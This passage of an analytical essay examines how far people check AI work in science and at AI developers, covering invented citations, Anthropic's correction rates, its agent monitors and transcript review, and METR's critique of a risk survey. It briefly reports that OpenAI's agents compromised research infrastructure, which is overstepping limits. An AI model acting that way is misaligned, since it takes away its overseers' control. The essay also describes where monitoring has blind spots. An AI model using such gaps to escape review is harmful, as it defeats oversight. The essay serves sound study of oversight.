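The account gives reasons both to trust expert checking and to doubt it. Schwartz had the expertise to find the central mistake, and he published a result he is proud of in two weeks instead of the year he would have expected. He caught the mistake because he checked every step of one calculation he already understood. A researcher with ten such drafts to check, or one about a method she has never used, would be less likely to find the same mistake. Anthropic published this account of its own model, and newer models may make fewer of these errors.

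Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence* describes similar work by the physicist David Shih. Claude wrote code, ran experiments and helped write the paper, but it made mistakes and sometimes repeated them, so Shih had to supervise it carefully. We can't judge from cases like these how often this happens.

### Invented references

Invented references are one kind of AI error that researchers can count in published work. References are also among the easiest AI outputs to check, because a search usually shows within a minute whether the cited work exists.

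Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 for invented references (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). GPTZero sells AI detection, so it had an interest in finding problems, but its staff checked each flagged reference by hand. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the 100 invented references were in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted, and three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. In a statement quoted in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), the NeurIPS board said that reviewers in 2025 had instructions to flag invented references.

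Invented references also appear in papers at language technology conferences, another field whose authors know AI well. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP and checked the suspicious references by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest conference they examined, 3.7% of papers had at least one. They consider these figures a lower bound. Most of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references among dozens of real ones.

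Sakai and colleagues note that false references can also come from Google Scholar or reference-management software, so a false reference doesn't always mean that an author trusted a chatbot. They counted a reference as invented if at least two key details, such as the title and authors, matched no reliable source, so some may be garbled versions of references to real papers.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. To account for ordinary mistakes, they measured how far unmatched references had risen above their level before language models became common. They estimate that the collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. In August 2025 the rate was 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for social science and law. The rise was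 spread across many papers that each contained a small share of invented references, rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones.

Less experienced researchers published more invented references. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers, who are often the senior members of a team, had 62% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles, the difference was 27%. Expertise may help researchers catch invented references, because someone who knows the literature is more likely to notice an unfamiliar paper. But junior researchers may also use AI more, in which case they would publish more invented references even if they checked just as carefully. Larger teams published fewer, perhaps because more people read the reference list.

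An author who copies an invented reference from an AI tool without searching for it shows automation bias in the strict sense, since a one-minute search would have exposed the problem. Reviewers who miss the reference are a different case, because they were relying on the authors and may not have known that AI had supplied it. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained after journal review.

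A paper with an invented reference may still have sound experiments, since authors who are careless about the bibliography may be careful about the analysis. Coding errors, such as a faulty table join, can't be found by searching a database the way invented references can, so no comparable count of them exists. A low number of known coding errors would therefore be weak evidence that scientists catch them.

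Asking a language model to validate the list is no substitute for looking the references up. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models averaged 38% accuracy when judging whether citations were valid, which is worse than guessing. Conferences have begun to penalize carelessness. ACL announced in 2026 that it was rejecting, without review, papers with invented references, on the grounds that authors are responsible for everything in their manuscripts. In the checking formula, this shifts more of the loss onto authors, who decide whether to check.

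## How staff at AI developers supervise AI work

Staff at AI developers direct coding agents all day, often several at once, and the code and results they approve go into the next model. Almost everything outsiders know about this work comes from the developers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, academics and policy experts, describes such disclosures as patchy and voluntary.

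### What Anthropic's staff delegated in 2025

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their daily work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some may have taken the phrase to mean no checking and others light checking. In explaining their answers, engineers described working back and forth with Claude and validating its output, particularly on complex or high-stakes tasks.

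The staff mostly chose tasks in line with the checking formula, handing over work that was quick to check or in which a mistake did little harm. One employee said Claude was amazing wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

Two of these habits suit research less well. One engineer gave throwaway debugging and research code straight to Claude. Such code is low-stakes in a product, but in research its single run may produce the number in the paper. Other staff used Claude for things they knew little about, as long as the task seemed simple. One of them didn't know Linux well and relied on Claude to make up for it. Someone in that position can see that a command worked but would find it hard to notice any side effects.

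Staff disagreed about this. Some preferred to use Claude for work they knew well, where they could check its output. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a gifted junior engineer might have, and said that only someone with experience would have seen the problem. In that case expertise worked as a safeguard. But people can't report dangerous proposals they failed to recognise, so interviews will record more of the successes than the failures.

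Many staff said their trust in AI grew as they used it. One said he used Claude Code much as he used Google Maps, which he had first used only on unfamiliar routes and now followed on his daily commute, where he would "just trust that it considered all options". The comparison is partly fair, since the app has traffic data that the driver lacks. But a driver who gets a bad route finds out within the hour, so every trip tests his trust. An agent's bad decision about which data to exclude may never be discovered, so trust built on that kind of work hasn't been tested in the same way.

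According to the interviews, staff had also begun taking questions to Claude first that they used to ask colleagues, and one employee said that junior people came to him less often. A colleague who helps with a script sometimes notices that it solves the wrong problem. Staff lose that informal check when they ask Claude instead, even if Claude's answer is just as good. The experiments on individuals could not have detected this loss.

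### Eight times as much code

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude now wrote most of the code Anthropic merged, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. But they are close to the right measure of the work of review, because someone has to read them. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading her colleagues' changes in 2024 would need a full eight-hour working day if everyone now merged eight times as much and she read at the same speed.

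Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. This is mild evidence that its reviewers don't approve everything without reading it, since doing so would cause no delay. But a company under pressure can clear a bottleneck by reading less, not only by reading faster, and He and colleagues found that human review thinned as volume grew at another software company.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it can merge. When the company ran this tool on its past code, the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain. The gain could disappear, however, if human reviewers come to rely on the tool and catch fewer bugs themselves. In a hypothetical example, human reviewers catch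 60 of every 100 bugs and the tool catches a third of the other 40, which leaves about 27. If the reviewers then catch only 40, the tool catches a third of the remaining 60, and 40 bugs get through, as many as before the company had the tool.

The one-third figure also concerns failures that were easy to notice, because users can tell when a website breaks. No one may notice when an analysis leaves out three bad training runs, so the figure is a poor guide to how well the tool would do on research code.

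Anthropic quotes two employees on how the change felt. One had not written any code in about five months. The other said that on good days everything was automated, but on bad days everything broke for reasons he couldn't work out, and he realised that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". He discovered that he had lost track of his own work only because something failed visibly. Anthropic chose these quotations, so they don't show how common the experience is.

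### Better work or less scrutiny

Over the year to mid-2026, Anthropic's staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often, even on problems with no clear specification. Anthropic concludes that Claude writes code that works, citing the success rate of Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, that rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

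The success rate is weaker evidence of good work than it seems. Claude again judged the sessions, and it counted one as successful if the agent clearly accomplished the user's task without requiring corrections. An engineer who stops correcting the agent therefore tends to raise its success rate, whether she stopped because the work was good or because she no longer checked it closely.

Suppose a share *e* of the agent's outputs contain an error and staff notice a share *k* of those errors. They then correct *e* × *k* of the outputs and accept errors in *e* × (1 − *k*). The table shows three hypothetical ways the correction rate could fall from 20% to 10%.

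| | Outputs with an error | Errors that staff notice | Outputs corrected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Better work | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Less scrutiny | 40% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Some of each | 30% | 33% | 10% | 20% |

In the last row the agent makes a quarter fewer errors, but staff accept as many as they did at the start.

Improvements in the AI's work must explain a good part of the real decline. Anthropic tests every new model by having Claude speed up a small training program that must still pass fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, a result that does not depend on how closely anyone was paying attention. It is still unclear whether scrutiny also fell, and by how much.

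A company could most directly estimate *k*, the share of errors its staff catch, by planting known flaws in agents' work and recording how many the staff find. Dividing the correction rate by *k* would then give *e*, the agents' error rate. If staff correct 10% of outputs and catch a quarter of the planted flaws, the agent probably errs 40% of the time. Blind audits of accepted work, in which the auditor doesn't know what the first reviewer decided, would directly measure the errors that staff accepted.

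The company could also look at when corrections fell. A sharp drop on the day a new model arrives suggests that the new model does better work. A slow decline between releases, while staff use the same model on similar tasks, suggests that they either got better at instructing it or got used to accepting its output. Records of which logs and files staff opened before approving a change would help distinguish between those two explanations.

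Pistillo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no developer had published how many planted flaws its human reviewers catch. Anthropic's retrospective test comes closest, but it measured the automated reviewer. Without such a figure for human reviewers, the decline in corrections is compatible with every row of the table.

### Taking the agent's advice on what to do next

Anthropic has published one comparison relevant to when its researchers *should* defer to AI. From Claude Code sessions in early 2026, the company selected 129 moments when researchers investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, had started on a detour. Various Claude models were given the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude with access to the session's outcome judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated the model's step better in 51%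 of comparisons for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026.

Anthropic had chosen moments when the human was known to have gone wrong, so it ran the same test on 127 other moments when the human's next move was already strong. The models won only about 20% of the time in this second set.

From these two results, one can calculate when a researcher would gain by always taking the model's suggestion. Suppose each of her decisions resembles one set or the other, and a share *q* of them are detours. The model's step is then better in 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of cases, which exceeds one half only if *q* is above 68%. Few competent researchers go astray that often, so always deferring on direction would have left most of them worse off. Deferring only on the detours would have helped, but a researcher who could recognise a detour beforehand wouldn't take it. A model's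 disagreement might at least prompt her to reconsider before going ahead.

The judge was another Claude, which may favour Claude's approach to a problem. If so, the case for deferring to Claude on direction was even weaker.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

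In the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a human four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. In the remaining cases, researchers may have read the work and found nothing to change, or may not have read it.

The two companies count success differently. Anthropic's measure excludes sessions that required corrections, while OpenAI's includes tasks in which people stepped in. Many of OpenAI's successes might be failures by Anthropic's definition, so comparing the two companies' success rates shows little about whose agents are better or whose staff are more careful.

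OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A classifier has more trouble judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion than whether a program runs faster. The omitted tasks probably include many that most need a human check.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and more researchers were running four or more agents at a time. An average researcher therefore had about 25 hours of agent activity to supervise each day. If she spent two hours reviewing it, she had roughly five minutes per hour of agent work, enough to read a summary and open one log. That may be plenty if the agent spent the hour waiting for a training run, but much too little if it was deciding how to analyse the results.

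Researchers at OpenAI have also changed how they ask for help. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI describes this as removing a bottleneck, and it surely saved time, but it also meant that fewer experiments were looked at by someone outside the project.

### Thirty thousand agents and fifty transcripts

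Later that September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's research AI performs. The index runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

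The index records how work was divided, but it doesn't measure the human supervision assumed at AL4. A researcher could count as supervising a task that Claude leads whether they read every line of a long analysis or approve it after a glance.

Claude also measured how much of Anthropic's AI R&D it leads. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff had carried them out and how much AI had contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Using a second Claude for the rating protects against a mistake by one of them, but not against a tendency they share, such as giving Claude too much credit.

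The same release has the most detailed figures yet on how Anthropic monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000. A second system examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to a person.

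Business Today adds that this second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If so, agents produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people saw about one in every one to two million of them through the monitoring system. The researchers who direct the agents see many more as they work, but they are not acting as a second, separate check.

Reading 50 transcripts a week can be reasonable if the automated ranking is good. If one transcript in 10,000 contained something serious, a person who read 50 random ones a week would expect to find one about every four years. Reviewers therefore depend almost entirely on the ranking to find rare problems. If it misses a kind of problem, they will read their 50 transcripts carefully and never see it. Adding a few dozen random transcripts wouldn't fix this for rare sabotage, but it could reveal common errors that the ranking places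 too low.

### Judging safety by asking staff

Developers rely partly on tests and partly on their staff's judgment to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research was very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests no longer helped because its models had reached the top of the scale, so the argument rested mainly on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

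METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, sent to Anthropic in April 2026, found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If sixteen people had each thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen that answer, and the report could have stated that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

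METR considered it plausible that the survey's wording would also nudge staff toward understating the model's abilities. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, which can bias the results toward lower risk even if each follow-up is honest. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic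 for counting this as a no.

METR doubts staff surveys partly because experienced developers in its own trial misjudged whether AI had made them faster. The Anthropic employees surveyed had the harder task of judging what a model could do with better tools, perhaps after using it only briefly.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The conclusion was therefore probably right even though the evidence for it was poor, but relying on poor evidence will do harm if a conclusion is wrong.

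METR also objected that ruling out full automation is not enough, because progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. That autumn, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, while humans remained in charge. The true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

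Staff opinion erred in the other direction if taken as a measure of the company's speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because one person's gain is not the company's. Staff could write code twelve times as fast while the company progressed only twice as fast, if most of the delay lies elsewhere. Still, a company that judged the pace of its research by its staff's impressions could have been far off in both February and October, in opposite directions.

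AI also helps make the training material for later models and the tools that grade them. At the July 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading developer described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. This was far more than he could have built himself, and presumably more than he could inspect. Inspecting them for ten minutes each would take him about four working weeks. Toner and colleagues add that developers use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, which once took human judgement. A flaw in one of those environments could therefore shape a new model without anyone having specifically approved that environment.

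OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 does not show whether staff had trusted their agents too much. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. It shut down the service on which it ran training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI says the remedy was to harden its research environments and widen the coverage of its monitoring systems. Wider coverage implies that the monitors had been missing some activity, but not that people had ignored warnings or left logs unread. OpenAI doesn't report either in its account of its research.

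### Cockpits, clinics and laboratories

The experiments on pilots and doctors resemble work at AI developers in some respects. In both settings, the machine is usually right. A researcher who runs four agents while doing her own work also divides her attention, much as Parasuraman's participants did in the flight simulator.

Staff at AI developers have advantages over radiologists using an unfamiliar product, such as time to run a test and colleagues who built the model. Toner and colleagues think that staff at leading developers are also well placed to choose suitable tasks for their models, because they know the models' strengths and weaknesses. This is the best argument for expecting them to do better than the radiologists, and Anthropic's employees did seem to choose their tasks in roughly this way.

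Knowing where a model tends to fail helps most when the researcher can describe the failure beforehand and test for it, but much of the output is open-ended. A pilot who sees an engine-fire warning knows which five indicators to check, while someone reading an agent's explanation of why a model improved has to work out what would contradict it. Researchers also get slower feedback. A pilot finds out within minutes that a shutdown was wrong, but a mistaken conclusion about training data may influence decisions for months before anyone traces a disappointing model back to it, if anyone does.

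At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, reviews it before people merge it, judges whether the session succeeded and rates how much of the research Claude led. Each of these uses may be sensible by itself, but together they mean that much of the evidence staff could use to check Claude's work also comes from Claude. A pilot, by contrast, can check a fire alarm against instruments that work independently of it.

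Competition makes it harder for staff to spend time checking AI output. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers already struggle to understand this output fully, and more automation would probably leave them with fewer results a human can follow and less time for review. They expect competitive pressure to drive companies to automate as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike the effects. Airlines and hospitals also compete, but they don't usually gain an advantage over rivals by checking their instruments less.

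How long human supervision will matter depends on how AI progress unfolds, a question on which workshop participants did not resolve their disagreement. Some expected AI to automate more and more of the work until progress compounds and human understanding of the research drops toward zero. On that view, the habits of today's reviewers matter for a few years at most, though a misaligned system may become established in those years. Others thought progress would stall because each improvement would yield too little to drive the next. A third view relies on Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that speeding up some parts of a process helps only until the slow parts take up most of the time. On this view, people would stay closely involved because some tasks resist automation, and checking results could well be one of them. Anthropic treats its code-review bottleneck as a sign of Amdahl's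 law.

A fourth view is that researchers will keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so humans will stay central however fast the field moves. Human oversight could still weaken in this outcome, even though it seems the safest, because people would concentrate on the new work while agents did the old work in the background. Complacency appeared in the flight simulator under the same conditions.

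Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, since each camp can explain away results that favour the other. METR's later finding of a twofold acceleration fits better with expectations of rapid progress, but a believer in bottlenecks can reply that easily measured tasks were always going to speed up first. The workshop report proposes several indicators, including how often humans review or intervene in AI work. It would be useful for a company to publish this rate, but a low rate would be open to the same two interpretations as Anthropic's falling correction rate unless the company also measured what its reviewers missed.

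Accident investigators in aviation also publish what went wrong, so every airline can learn from it. The public knows much less about how AI developers work. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check.
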